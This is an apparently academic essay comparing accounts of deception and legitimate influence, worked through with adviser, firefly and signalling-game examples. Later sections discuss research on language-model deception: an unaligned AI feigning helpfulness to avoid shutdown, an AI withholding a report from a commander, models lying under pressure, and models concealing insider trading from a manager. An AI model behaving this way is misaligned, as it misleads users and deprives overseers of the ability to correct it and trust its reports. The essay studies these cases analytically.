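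Listeners often lack that protection. To be calibrated, a listener needs to know how often the sender's messages turn out to be true, and most people buy vacuum cleaners too rarely to find out. In Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, most of the readers who talked to a promotional chatbot didn't report noticing its bias, so they couldn't correct for it.

The opportunist treats every customer the same way, but by the log score its influence is legitimate for a customer at 90% and illegitimate for one at 95%, which is awkward for the accuracy view. One could reply that a sender should take listeners as they are, much as a pharmacist should consider whether customers can read the label. That seems reasonable when the sender knows how much listeners trust it, but it is less reasonable to blame a sender for credulity it could not detect.

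### When single messages mislead

The opportunist falsely calls one product in four "good", and in those cases the probability a calibrated listener gives to the truth falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The listener's beliefs become more accurate on average only because the gains from true messages outweigh this loss.

Fallis and Lewis show that such messages can persist even when both sides have adapted to each other. In their example, females of a simple species are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, in equal numbers, and signal their type to males. The terrestrial females give the "terrestrial" signal seven times out of nine and the "amphibious" signal otherwise. The amphibious females do the reverse, and the aquatic females always signal truthfully. When a female sends either of the first two signals, the male can't do better than to meet her on the beach. Both terrestrial and amphibious females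 want this, so nobody has a reason to change.

When an amphibious female gives the "terrestrial" signal, the male's probabilities for the three types go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (7/9, 2/9, 0). He has ruled out a false possibility, but the probability he gives the truth has fallen from 1/3 to 2/9. Fallis and Lewis avoid choosing a scoring rule by comparing both beliefs with (2/3, 1/3, 0). That belief is no more accurate than the starting point, since it gives the truth the same probability and puts all the rest on one false state. The male's new belief is less accurate still, because it moves probability from the truth to that false state. So the signal misleads him, even though he reads the signals correctly and gains 1.08 bits per encounter on average.

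The rules don't always agree about single messages either. A reader's comment on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* describes someone searching for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west. Two-thirds of witnesses want to help, and the rest want to send the seeker the opposite way. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker, who knows the proportion of hostile witnesses, now gives south a probability of 2/3 and north 1/3. The probability of the truth has risen from 1/4, so the log score improves, but the seeker walks directly away from the object. The Brier score gets worse, from 0.75 to 0.89, because it also depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the wrong directions. The Brier score seems to be the better measure in this case.

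If legitimacy depends on each message, the opportunist's false praise is illegitimate under the accuracy view, but so is a careful adviser's occasional wrong answer, which has the same effect on the listener's belief. If legitimacy depends on the average across messages, no sender can wrong a calibrated listener.

### The firefly that no longer misleads

The hardest case for the accuracy view is that of predatory fireflies that specialise in mimicking the mating signals of other species. *Firefly Femmes Fatales* (El-Hani, Queiroz and Stjernfelt, 2009) discusses James Lloyd's research on them. A female of the genus *Photuris* answers a male *Photinus* as a female of his own species would, and eats him when he arrives. Skyrms took this to be an obvious case of deception.

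*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives a simplified version with numbers. A patch of forest contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a firefly that sees a flash is certain that a mate is there. When the first predator imitates the flash, it badly misleads the firefly, whose probability for a predator falls from 1/6 to zero.

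Suppose the prey then evolve to respond to the flash as it is now used. A flash means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. When a predator flashes, the probability of the truth, that a predator is there, doubles from 1/6 to 1/3. The flash rules out the empty patch but doesn't change the ratio of mates to predators, just as the empty cup didn't change the ratio between the other two cups. Fallis and Lewis accept the consequence, arguing that at equilibrium the predator's flash is sneaky but neither misleading nor deceptive.

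The opportunist's false praise lowers the probability of the truth even for a listener who has fully adapted, because there are only two possibilities, good and bad, and no third one for the message to rule out. The firefly's flash avoids this only because it also correctly indicates that something is there.

This suggests that the firefly result depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. Another comment on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* points out that a predator's flash moves the probability of a predator in the right direction but the probability of a mate in the wrong one. If the question is just whether there is a mate, the true answer is "no", and the flash lowers the probability of that answer from 2/3 to 1/3, so it misleads the prey even at equilibrium. This division also affects mutual information. Once predators flash and the prey have adapted, the flash carries more information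 about the three possibilities than before (1 bit instead of 0.92) but half as much about whether there is a mate (0.46 bits instead of 0.92).

A similar problem arises with people in an example from a further comment, where almost everyone is honest about their character. Good people make up 49% of the population, honest evil people another 49%, and evil people who lie about it the remaining 2%. You ask a stranger whether they are good, and they say yes. If the stranger is an evil liar, your probability that they are an evil liar has correctly risen from 2% to 4%. But your probability that they are evil at all has dropped from 51% to 4%, as the liar intended.

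Always asking the coarser question does not solve the problem, as the cup game shows. If the ball is under the second cup and the question is whether it is under the first, finding the third cup empty lowers the probability of the right answer from 2/3 to 1/2. The choice of question therefore needs a justification, and the most natural one is the decision the listener faces. A firefly deciding whether to approach needs to know whether it will find a mate. Choosing the question this way preserves the common-sense judgment about the firefly, but who has been misled then depends on the listener's decision as well as on accuracy.

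Fallis and Lewis also considered saying that a message can mislead without making the listener's beliefs less accurate, but then the empty cup would again count as misleading. They also considered saying that deception requires only keeping someone from learning more, but most philosophers would call that keeping someone in the dark rather than deception. They later changed their minds about the firefly. *Animal deception and the content of signals* (Fallis and Lewis 2021) gives a new account of what signals mean, on which the mimic does mislead the receiver. Birch's proposal that a signal means what it would indicate if each state had its own signal would also make the flash false.

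Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, conclude more broadly that no purely informational account of deception can work. In their view, a deceptive trait has the function of producing the same representation in the receiver as the thing it copies, but falsely. The predator's flash is meant to make the male represent a mate when none is there. By contrast, monarch and viceroy butterflies both taste bad and look alike, so a bird can't tell which one it is seeing, but the resemblance doesn't make it represent anything false.

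Their account matches most people's judgment about fireflies, but it requires a theory of what a firefly represents. The accuracy view needs only the listener's probabilities and the facts. This is an advantage when the listener is a human or an AI system that can state its probabilities, and it may outweigh some odd conclusions about insects.

### Comparing a message with the alternatives

All of these tests compare the listener's belief with what it was before the message. Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, compares it with what the listener would have believed after a different message. Informally, a message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the listener closer to the truth. More exactly, message m is deceptive in a given state if there is an available message n, which leaves the true state some probability, such that

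belief after m = p × (belief after n) + (1 − p) × (a belief that rules out the truth)

for some p from 0 up to but not including 1. In other words, the belief that m produces is the belief that n would have produced, diluted with error.

When a product is bad but carries a commission, the opportunist says "good". A calibrated listener then assigns a probability of 1/3 to the truth, whereas "bad" would have made the listener certain of it. The message is deceptive because the resulting belief combines the accurate belief that "bad" would have produced, with a weight of 1/3, and the false belief that the product is good, with a weight of 2/3. When the product is good, no other message available to the opportunist would give the listener a more accurate belief, so "good" is not deceptive even though the listener assigns only a 2/3 probability to the truth.

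Sobel had two reasons for not using the listener's earlier belief as the baseline. Suppose a customer distrusts salespeople so much that anything one says lowers the customer's confidence in the machine to 20%. If the machine is good, every message moves the customer further from the truth, so by that baseline even an honest adviser couldn't avoid misleading. It also makes little sense to blame any particular message when the customer reacts to all of them in the same way. Under Sobel's definition, a sender with a finite set of messages can always avoid deception, and nobody can deceive a listener who reacts to all messages alike.

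The definition separates deception from lying. If everyone knows that letters of recommendation are exaggerated, and readers discount them correctly, the letters contain lies but don't deceive. Sobel agrees that a rational listener is not deceived "on average", although particular messages can deceive.

The difference between the two baselines matters most when a sender tells part of the truth. If the street performer knows the ball is under the second cup and tells you only that it isn't under the third, you are closer to the truth than before, so Fallis and Lewis would say that you have not been misled. But if the performer could have told you where the ball was, and you would have believed it, the partial answer is deceptive by Sobel's definition. Leaving out information can also be deceptive under the US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines, which Sobel discusses.

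On this view, whether the firefly's flash is deceptive depends on what else the firefly could do. If it could only stay dark instead, and darkness would convince the prey that nothing is there, then no available message would leave the prey closer to the truth, and the flash is not deceptive. If the firefly could also give a glow that the prey would recognise as a predator's, the flash is deceptive, even though the prey sees the same flash and draws the same conclusion in both cases.

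This makes Sobel's definition demanding for a knowledgeable sender whom listeners trust. Whenever such a sender could reveal the whole truth and be believed, saying anything less is deceptive, even if the sender is a doctor sparing a patient the details of a terminal diagnosis. Sobel accepts this and treats whether a deception does any harm as a separate question. As a standard for legitimate influence, though, the definition would need to allow for what the listener wants to know and has time to hear. An adviser who answers a question about reliability shouldn't have to recite every repair record to avoid being called deceptive.

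## The sender's-belief view and the problem of the mistaken sender

A careful adviser misreads a repair record and tells a customer that a bad vacuum cleaner is reliable. An adviser on commission reads the same record correctly and tells another customer the same thing. Both customers' confidence in a bad machine rises from 50% to 90%, so on the accuracy view the two messages are equally illegitimate. Yet most people would say only the adviser on commission deceived anyone. The sender's-belief view explains this judgment, because the careful adviser passed on a belief they held, while the adviser on commission tried to produce one they didn't hold.

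### Error and deceit

The dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) objects that this covers too much. A white object would deceive people whenever it looked red in a certain light, and so would anyone who passed on an honest mistake. In the entry's example, Steffi wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday, tells Paul so, and Paul believes her. The traditional definition excludes both cases by requiring that the deceiver cause the false belief intentionally, and know or believe that it is false.

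Philosophers who hold that deceiving must be intentional, such as Carson, say that Steffi misled Paul but did not deceive him. Others, including Chisholm and Feehan, hold that people can deceive by mistake. The choice of word matters little, but mistaken and deliberate falsehoods call for different responses. Paul should check Steffi's information more carefully in future, but he has no reason to suspect her motives.

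The traditional definition, though, leaves out deceivers who have no belief either way. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Michael didn't believe that the bridge was dangerous, so by the traditional definition he didn't deceive her. Carson's modified definition counts this as deception because it requires only that the deceiver does not believe the claim. An adviser who praises every machine without opening the repair records is in Michael's position.

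### Surprise by the sender's own lights

The sender's-belief view also has a mathematical form. A sender deceives when, judging by its own model of the world and of the listener, it expects the message to make the listener more surprised by the truth. In symbols, message m is deceptive when

E[−log₂ q(w | m)] > E[−log₂ q(w)]

Here q(w) is the probability the listener gives to state w before the message, and q(w | m) is the probability afterwards. The listener's surprise on learning that w holds is −log₂ q(w), which is the log score with its sign reversed. E is an average weighted by the sender's own probabilities. So the criterion measures accuracy as the accuracy view does, but against the sender's beliefs about the facts rather than the facts themselves.

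Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that a machine is good, which gives an expected surprise of 1 bit, and every adviser knows that the word "reliable" will raise the customer's estimate to 90%. An adviser who is 90% sure that the machine is good expects the surprise to fall to 0.47 bits, so this adviser does not deceive, even if the machine is bad. An adviser who is 90% sure that the machine is bad expects the surprise to rise to 3.00 bits, and so deceives. An adviser who never examined the machine and puts the chance at 50% expects the surprise to rise to 1.74 bits, so this adviser also deceives, as Carson's definition requires.

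Under this criterion, overselling can also count as deception. An adviser who is 70% sure that the machine is good, but makes the customer much surer, expects the customer's surprise to be 1.10 bits, slightly more than before the message. This adviser could raise the customer's confidence to about 86% before the exaggeration counted as deception.

The criterion doesn't mention intention, so it can apply to any system that models the world and its listeners and uses both models to choose messages. It covers true statements as well as false ones. One weakness is that it measures change from what the listener believed before the message. Suppose a customer is wrongly confident in a bad machine and is about to look up some reviews, and an adviser who knows better says there's no need. The customer's confidence doesn't change, so the expected surprise doesn't rise and the criterion isn't met.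 But many philosophers count causing someone to keep a false belief as deceiving them. To cover this case, the criterion would have to compare the customer's belief with what it would have been without the adviser's message, much as Sobel compares each message with the alternatives.

### The patient and the cardiologist

A sender can expect a message to move an expert listener's beliefs away from its own without deceiving the listener. Deception therefore can't be defined by that expectation, even though such a definition might seem simpler. Suppose a patient has strange heart symptoms that could come from either of two conditions. The patient thinks the two are equally likely, and so does the cardiologist before hearing the symptoms. The patient expects that the cardiologist, on hearing them, will become 95% confident of one condition and will be right 95% of the time, but can't predict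 which condition it will be.

The patient expects an honest description of the symptoms to create a disagreement, with the patient still at 50% and the cardiologist at 95% or 5%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them rises from zero to 1.20 bits, so this is deception under the simpler definition. It isn't deception under the surprise criterion, because the cardiologist's expected surprise falls from 1 bit to 0.29 bits.

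To see where the two definitions part, write p(w) for the sender's probabilities. For any particular belief the listener might end up with, the increase in divergence is

Σ p(w) [log₂ p(w) − log₂ q(w | m)] − Σ p(w) [log₂ p(w) − log₂ q(w)] = Σ p(w) [log₂ q(w) − log₂ q(w | m)]

The sender's log₂ p(w) cancels. The remaining expression has the form of an increase in expected surprise, with every state weighted by p(w) whatever the listener has come to believe. This weighting is correct only if the sender regards the listener's belief as independent of the world state. In the example, independence would mean that a confident cardiologist is as likely to be wrong as right, and the expected surprise would be 2.20 bits. But the cardiologist's diagnosis depends on what is wrong with the heart, which is why the patient made the appointment.

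An honest sender often hopes the listener will use the message to reach a better conclusion than the sender could, as anyone who reports evidence to an expert does. Honesty therefore can't mean trying to make listeners agree with you, which is a good reason to prefer the surprise criterion.

### Comparing the listener with someone who saw the fact

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, avoid the sender's beliefs altogether, because it is contentious to attribute beliefs and intentions to AI systems. They ask instead how the listener would have acted after observing the fact directly. Their definition applies to a game at equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. A sender has an incentive to deceive a listener about a fact when two conditions hold:

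- The sender has an incentive to influence the listener's decision, but would have none if the listener could observe the fact.
- The listener decides differently from how they would if they observed the fact and the sender's strategy stayed the same.

In their main example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with human preferences, and it knows which type it is. A human sees only whether it behaves helpfully and then decides whether to shut it down. The system gains 1 point for behaviour that suits its type and loses 1 for behaviour that doesn't. It also gains 10 if the human leaves it on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. In the equilibrium they examine, the system always helps and the human never shuts it down. A human who could see the system's type would shut it down whenever it was unaligned, so an unaligned system has an incentive to deceive.

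So far this is consistent with the sender's-belief view. But in another of Ward and colleagues' examples, the system doesn't know the fact either. An AI system in a nuclear command centre can deliver an intelligence report to a human commander or block it, without seeing its contents. The commander wants to launch only if the report predicts an incoming attack, while the system's goal is to prevent any launch. If an attack is likely, the commander would launch without the report, so the system delivers it because it might lead the commander to hold back. If an attack is unlikely, the commander wouldn't launch without the report, so the system blocks it. Blocking the report counts as deception under their definition, because a commander who had read it would sometimes have acted differently.

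The sender's-belief view has trouble with the blocked report, because the system hasn't given the commander any belief that the system itself rejects. By the surprise criterion, the system has done nothing, since the commander's probabilities haven't changed. The information view handles the case better. If the system's goal had been for the commander to make the right decision, the commander would have seen the report, so the commander's belief depends on the system's goal. The goal term for that belief, I(G;B | W), is therefore above zero, even though the system has no information about W.

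However, Ward and colleagues' definition also covers honest mistakes. Suppose an adviser misreads one repair record in ten and gains only when the customer chooses well. The advice influences the customer's decision, but would not influence a customer who could see the machine's quality. One time in ten, the customer decides differently from someone who could see the quality. Both conditions hold, so by this definition the well-meaning adviser has an "incentive to deceive". The same incentive is present even when a system predicts a diamond's location in coordinates too precise for its operator to understand, although the prediction leaves the operator as uncertain as before.

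Ward and colleagues see their definition's great generality as both a strength and a weakness. They prove that, when the sender affects the listener's payoff only through the listener's decision, no strategy serves the listener better than a truthful one. A designer who needs a guarantee about a nuclear command system might well want to rule out every departure from the truth, whatever its cause. They note that a definition based on honesty, where the agent accurately signals its own beliefs, would exclude the blocked report. But it would give weaker assurance, because a system could satisfy it and still deceive by manipulating its own beliefs.

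### How much a mistaken sender informs

The information view has to deal with mistaken senders too. Suppose good and bad machines are equally common, and a sincere adviser is wrong about a fraction e of them, at random. The adviser always says what they believe. The message then carries

I(W;M) = 1 − h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

The function h is the *binary entropy*, the uncertainty about whether an event with probability e happens. It is zero when e is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when e is ½. It is symmetric, so error rates of 10% and 90% give the same result.

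| Error rate | Information in the message (bits) | Messages that are true | Gain in log score for a customer who gives each message 90% credence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100% | 0.848 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 90% | 0.531 |
| 25% | 0.189 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | −0.737 |
| 75% | 0.189 | 25% | −1.529 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 10% | −2.005 |

An adviser who mistakes the column of faults in the records for the column of passes could be sincerely wrong nine times out of ten. Their messages would carry as much information as those of an adviser who is wrong one time in ten, because someone who knew about the mix-up could reverse each message and be right 90% of the time. A customer who trusts the messages would be wrong 90% of the time and would have a better log score without the advice. Advice starts to harm this customer's score at an error rate of about 27%.

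The confused adviser's influence is objectionable on the accuracy view, but not on the sender's-belief view or the information view. It isn't objectionable on the information view because the advice increases I(W;B), regardless of the adviser's goal. That is the right verdict on the adviser's conduct, but it describes poorly what happened to the customer, and the same poor description arises with the adviser who deliberately reverses every message.

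The adviser who is wrong half the time sends random messages, which carry no information about the machine or about a commission. Anyone who treats a low information score as evidence of manipulation will therefore accuse incompetent people of dishonesty.

### Four cases

Sincerity and accuracy can vary separately, which gives four cases. In each, the adviser says "reliable" and the customer believes it. A sincere adviser would say what they believe with or without a commission. An insincere adviser would do so without one, but says "reliable" because of the commission.

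| Adviser | Adviser's belief | Machine | Information view | Accuracy view | Sender's-belief view | Interests view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, accurate | Good | Good | Legitimate | Legitimate | Legitimate | Customer gains |
| Sincere, mistaken | Good | Bad | Legitimate | Illegitimate | Legitimate | Customer loses |
| Insincere, accurate | Bad | Bad | Illegitimate | Illegitimate | Illegitimate | Customer loses |
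| Insincere, mistaken | Bad | Good | Illegitimate | Legitimate | Illegitimate | Customer gains |

The insincere adviser with a mistaken belief tells the truth by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a famous example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. During the Spanish Civil War, Fascist guards interrogate a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins, so to mislead the guards he says that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris is in fact in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there.

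Ibbieta lied by the traditional definition, which says that a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false and makes with the intention that the hearer believe it. The statement need not be false. But he didn't deceive the guards about where Gris was, because deceiving requires success. The sender's-belief view should therefore be based on the attempt, not the result. The surprise criterion meets this requirement, since Ibbieta expected his answer to make the truth more surprising to the guards.

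On the accuracy view, Ibbieta's answer was fine because it brought the guards closer to the truth. That seems wrong as a judgment of the sender, whatever one thinks of lying to Fascists. The guards were lucky, and they would have no reason to expect the same luck if they trusted him again.

The information view agrees with the sender's-belief view in all four cases, without referring to anyone's beliefs. Its verdict on Ibbieta comes from holding the world fixed, with Gris in the cemetery, and changing Ibbieta's goal. If he had wanted to help the guards, he would have named the cousins' house. His answer depended on his goal, so the goal term is positive. However, this verdict applies to his way of answering, not to a single sentence. An observer who heard only "in the cemetery", and then found Gris there, could not have distinguished Ibbieta from an honest informant.

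The two views disagree when the sender's goal affects its beliefs as well as its words. Suppose an adviser on commission talks themselves into sincerely believing that a machine is good whenever it is good or carries a commission. Their messages are then exactly those of the opportunist, with 0.311 bits about the product and a goal term of 0.5 bits. The adviser is honest but mistaken on the sender's-belief view, while on the information view the customer's belief still depends on the commission, whether the commission changed the adviser's beliefs or only their words.

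The information view seems right about the influence here, even if the adviser deserves less blame than a liar. The customer loses the same amount either way, and the remedy in both cases is to remove the commission. An investigator looking for such bias should vary the commission while holding the repair records fixed, but should let the adviser's reading of the records vary, because the bias enters through that reading.

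### Measuring against the sender's beliefs

One could try to repair the information view by replacing I(W;B) with I(S;B), the information that the listener's belief carries about the sender's belief. A sender's honest errors would then no longer lower the score. A sincere adviser with a trusting customer would score a full bit at every error rate in the table above, provided the adviser calls as many machines good as bad.

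When the listener learns about the world only through the sender, I(W;B) cannot exceed I(W;S) or I(S;B). I(W;S) measures the sender's competence, and I(S;B) measures how well the sender conveys their view to the listener. Reporting these two separately is useful because a low I(W;B) could come from a failure of either competence or communication.

However, I(S;B) has serious problems as a test of legitimacy. An expert who always says the opposite of what they believe scores a full bit, and so does someone who sincerely reads the future in tea leaves, though their listeners learn nothing about the future. The adviser who came to believe in the machines that pay a commission scores 0.811 bits, the maximum for that adviser's beliefs, while the customer receives only 0.311 bits about the product. If a company rewarded an AI system for a high I(S;B), the system could increase its reward by changing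 its beliefs, which is the danger Ward and colleagues describe.

The sender's-belief view can also fail when a sender passes on good information without believing it. Jennifer Lackey devised a case of this kind, which Carter and Nickel quote in full in *On Testimony and Transmission*. Stella is a devout creationist who teaches the fourth grade. Her belief rests on faith, and she recognises that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it. She thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports. After consulting reliable sources in the library, she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. They believe her, and it seems natural to say that they now know this.

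Stella doesn't believe what she says. If she wants the pupils to believe it, as a teacher normally would, she meets the traditional definition of lying. By the surprise criterion, she also deceives them, because the lesson makes what she takes to be the truth about human origins more surprising. If S is her belief, I(S;B) is zero. Her faith would have been the same whatever the library books said, so the pupils' beliefs can't depend on it. They depend instead on the scientific evidence, because Stella would have taught a different ancestor if the books had supported one.

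Lackey was arguing against the idea that a hearer can learn something from a speaker only if the speaker knows it. Some defenders of the idea reply that somebody earlier in the chain must know it, in this case the biologists, and that Stella passes their knowledge along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists Dummett, Faulkner and Elizabeth Fricker among those who hold this view. Kletzl replies instead that Stella is really telling the class what the experts say, and she does believe that they say it.

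Carter and Nickel answer with a case in which nobody in the chain believes the claim. Three excellent physicists share a religious belief, and the existence of a certain particle would undermine it. One of them observes the particle and submits the finding to *Nature*. The other two referee the paper, repeat the experiment and confirm the result. Stella then teaches the result in a high school physics course. None of the four believes that the particle exists, yet the students seem to learn that it does. Kletzl's reply is less convincing here, because the physicist who made the discovery reports what an instrument showed rather than what another expert said.

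Audi worried instead that Stella would teach whatever her school required, true or false. If so, her pupils are right only because the school happens to require the truth. Carter and Nickel avoid this problem by making the physics course an elective in which she is free to leave the result out. A defender of the information view can accommodate Audi's point in the original case by asking whether the school's policy might really have been different. If so, the pupils' belief depends on the policy as well as on the evidence. If not, the policy is one of the background conditions that Dretske allows an investigator to treat as fixed.

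These cases suggest that S should stand for the sender's evidence rather than the sender's beliefs. Stella then passes, because her lesson follows her library notes, and the self-persuaded adviser fails, because their advice does not convey what the records show. But the original difficulty partly returns, because the careful adviser who misreads one record in ten now conveys only 0.531 bits about the records and is again penalized for honest error. No single choice of S excuses every honest error while catching every bias in how the sender forms beliefs. It is better to keep I(W;B) as the measure of how much the listener learned and to judge the sender's conduct separately by the goal term.

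### Separating error from deception in language models

The same question has become practical with language models, which state many falsehoods for various reasons. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, give the example of a model that tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The model could produce this same sentence for any of three reasons. It may lack accurate information and generate a plausible claim. It may have contrary information but agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may be pursuing an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief would serve.

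Shi and colleagues call all three deception. They define deception by its effect, as producing outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs, which lets them classify an output as deceptive before anyone knows what caused it. They then distinguish "behavioral" deception, which includes hallucination, from "strategic" deception, where the system selects a misleading output to advance an objective. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, warned that definitions without beliefs or intentions can fail to distinguish random falsehoods from strategic ones. They use a broad definition themselves, but suggest that "incidental falsehoods" might be a better name for the random ones. That usage seems clearer because, as Shi and colleagues themselves point out, correcting hallucination requires better information or calibration, while correcting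 strategic deception requires a different objective.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty and accuracy separately. They asked a model a factual question several times in a neutral way and took its consistent answer as its belief. Then they pressured the model to say something else, for example by asking it to write a misleading press statement. They counted a statement that contradicted the belief as a lie, and a belief that contradicted the facts as an inaccuracy. Ibbieta's answer would count as a lie on this test. Across the 27 models tested, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A test of accuracy alone would have made the larger models look more honest.

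This method depends on a neutral question revealing what the model believes, and that is much less reliable if the model has been trained to hide something. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model trained to claim the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or may just have learned to produce the words. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to show hidden behaviours, and found limited evidence that these models held beliefs contradicting their supposed lies. Earlier tests of lie detectors may therefore have counted sincere errors, or responses learned without belief, as lies.

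To get clearer cases, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. One model believed that its user was a woman. It used the feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Lie detectors that read a model's internal activity or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 when researchers prompted the underlying models to lie. On the models trained to lie, this fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, but partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

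They acknowledge a circularity in this approach. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from lies they can already detect somewhere. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests a newer probe, trained on 163,016 transcripts, on seven of the same models. But for any test that grades a detector against a model's beliefs, researchers still have to establish what those beliefs are.

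Another approach is to change the situation and see whether the falsehood changes with it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, studied two open-weight models and measured which answer each one favoured before it selected its words. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so a model can produce an answer that it rates as less likely. In one experiment, a model read a log with seven warnings and was asked whether there were more than five. When the sampling settings made a false answer possible, about one response in five was false, including some when the model favoured the true answer. These errors came from the selection of words and do not show a preference for misleading anyone.

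Shkolnikov then tested whether models preferred concealment more when it could mislead someone. The models played a trading system that had acted on inside information and had to report to a manager. In one version, the manager already knew where the information had come from, and in the other she didn't. Concealment brought no financial gain in either version. When the manager didn't know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in one model and 13 points higher in the other. Simply misreading the facts would not explain this difference, because the facts were the same in both versions.

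Like the goal term, this test keeps the facts fixed and checks what else the message depends on, so researchers don't have to establish what the model believes. The effect varied greatly with the wording of the question. It was 59 and 25 points for positively framed questions, but 8 points and 1 point for negatively framed ones. Shkolnikov also cautions that such a preference doesn't show that the aim to deceive originated with the model, since it could have come from the prompt or from training data. The aim's origin matters for deciding whether the model is an agent with aims of its own. It matters much less for the manager, because wherever the aim came from, her beliefs depend on what the model gains by concealment or on what she already knows, when they should depend on the trade.

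## The interests view: who gains from the message

An adviser praises a vacuum cleaner to earn a commission, without checking its repair records. The machine turns out to be excellent, and the customer is glad to own it. On the interests view, influence is illegitimate only when a message serves the sender at the listener's expense. Both gained here, so the customer has nothing to complain about.

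Biologists have a practical reason to think this way, since they need to distinguish deception from error in animals whose intentions, if they have any, nobody can examine. Artiga and Paternotte (2017) explain in *Deception* that most biologists look instead at costs and benefits, usually measured in survival and reproduction. A monkey that mistakes a shadow for a leopard gains nothing from its false alarm. But when low-ranking capuchins give alarm calls with no predator present, the calls distract the dominant animals and leave more food for the caller.

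### Skyrms's definition

Skyrms called a message deceptive when senders use misinformation systematically and it "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver". Misinformation, as before, lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Skyrms measured benefit and expense against what would have happened if the listener had known the true state for certain. If the listener does *a* after the message, and would have done *a\** with full knowledge, then the message is deceptive when it misinforms and

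sender's payoff from *a* > sender's payoff from *a\**

listener's payoff from *a* < listener's payoff from *a\**

Skyrms illustrated this with a game that has three equally likely states and three acts. In Fallis and Lewis's version, terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic females send messages that help a male choose where to meet them. Each cell gives the female's payoff, then the male's.

| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
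|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females send the same message and aquatic females send a different one. A male who receives the shared message could choose dry land or water, where he would get 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 5. He is certain to get 8 at the beach, so he goes there. The female gets 10 instead of the 2 she would have got from a male who knew her type, while he gets 8 when he could have had 10. The message also raises the probability of a false state from 1/3 to 1/2, so it meets all of Skyrms's conditions. The arrangement is also stable, because neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

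Fallis and Lewis deny that this message misleads anyone, since it only rules out a false possibility, like the empty cup. But the verdict also depends on the comparison with full knowledge. A male who received no messages would do best to go to the water every time.

| Arrangement | Female's average payoff | Male's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 4 | 6.67 |
| Shared message for terrestrial and amphibious | 10 | 8.67 |
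| Full disclosure | 4.67 | 10 |

Messages that Skyrms calls deceptive leave the male 2 points better off on average than silence would. He loses only in comparison with full disclosure. Whether a message comes "at the listener's expense" therefore depends on what the listener was entitled to, which payoffs alone don't determine. A patient can expect a doctor to disclose a diagnosis, for example, but a poker player can't expect to be told an opponent's hand.

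### When the sender gains by accident

In Skyrms's definition, the sender's gain is meant to show that the listener isn't misled by accident, because natural selection or learning will tend to keep a misleading message in use if it benefits the sender. Fallis and Lewis argue that a gain over full disclosure doesn't guarantee this, and they give a counterexample with only two types of female, which are equally common.

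| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Amphibious | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

Terrestrial females signal "terrestrial" with probability 3/4 and otherwise send a noncommittal message. Amphibious females signal "terrestrial" and "amphibious" with probability 3/8 each, and otherwise send the noncommittal message. A male who receives "terrestrial" thinks it is true with probability 2/3 and goes to dry land. If the female is amphibious, this misinformation benefits her and harms him. She gets 4 instead of the 0 she would have got by disclosing her type, and he gets 0 instead of 10.

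Yet the false message is a poor choice for her, because the noncommittal one would have sent him to the beach and given her 12. Amphibious females average 4.5 with this mixture of messages, so a process that favours messages with above-average payoffs would gradually eliminate the false one. Females overall would also do better by always sending the same message, which would give them 12. The mixture gives them 8.25 on average, though this is still more than the 6 they would get by disclosing everything.

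Fallis and Lewis concede that the false message could still be deception if the females had previously been disclosing everything, because switching to it would then have benefited them. If they had previously revealed nothing, it looks like a blunder, even though the payoffs are the same in both histories.

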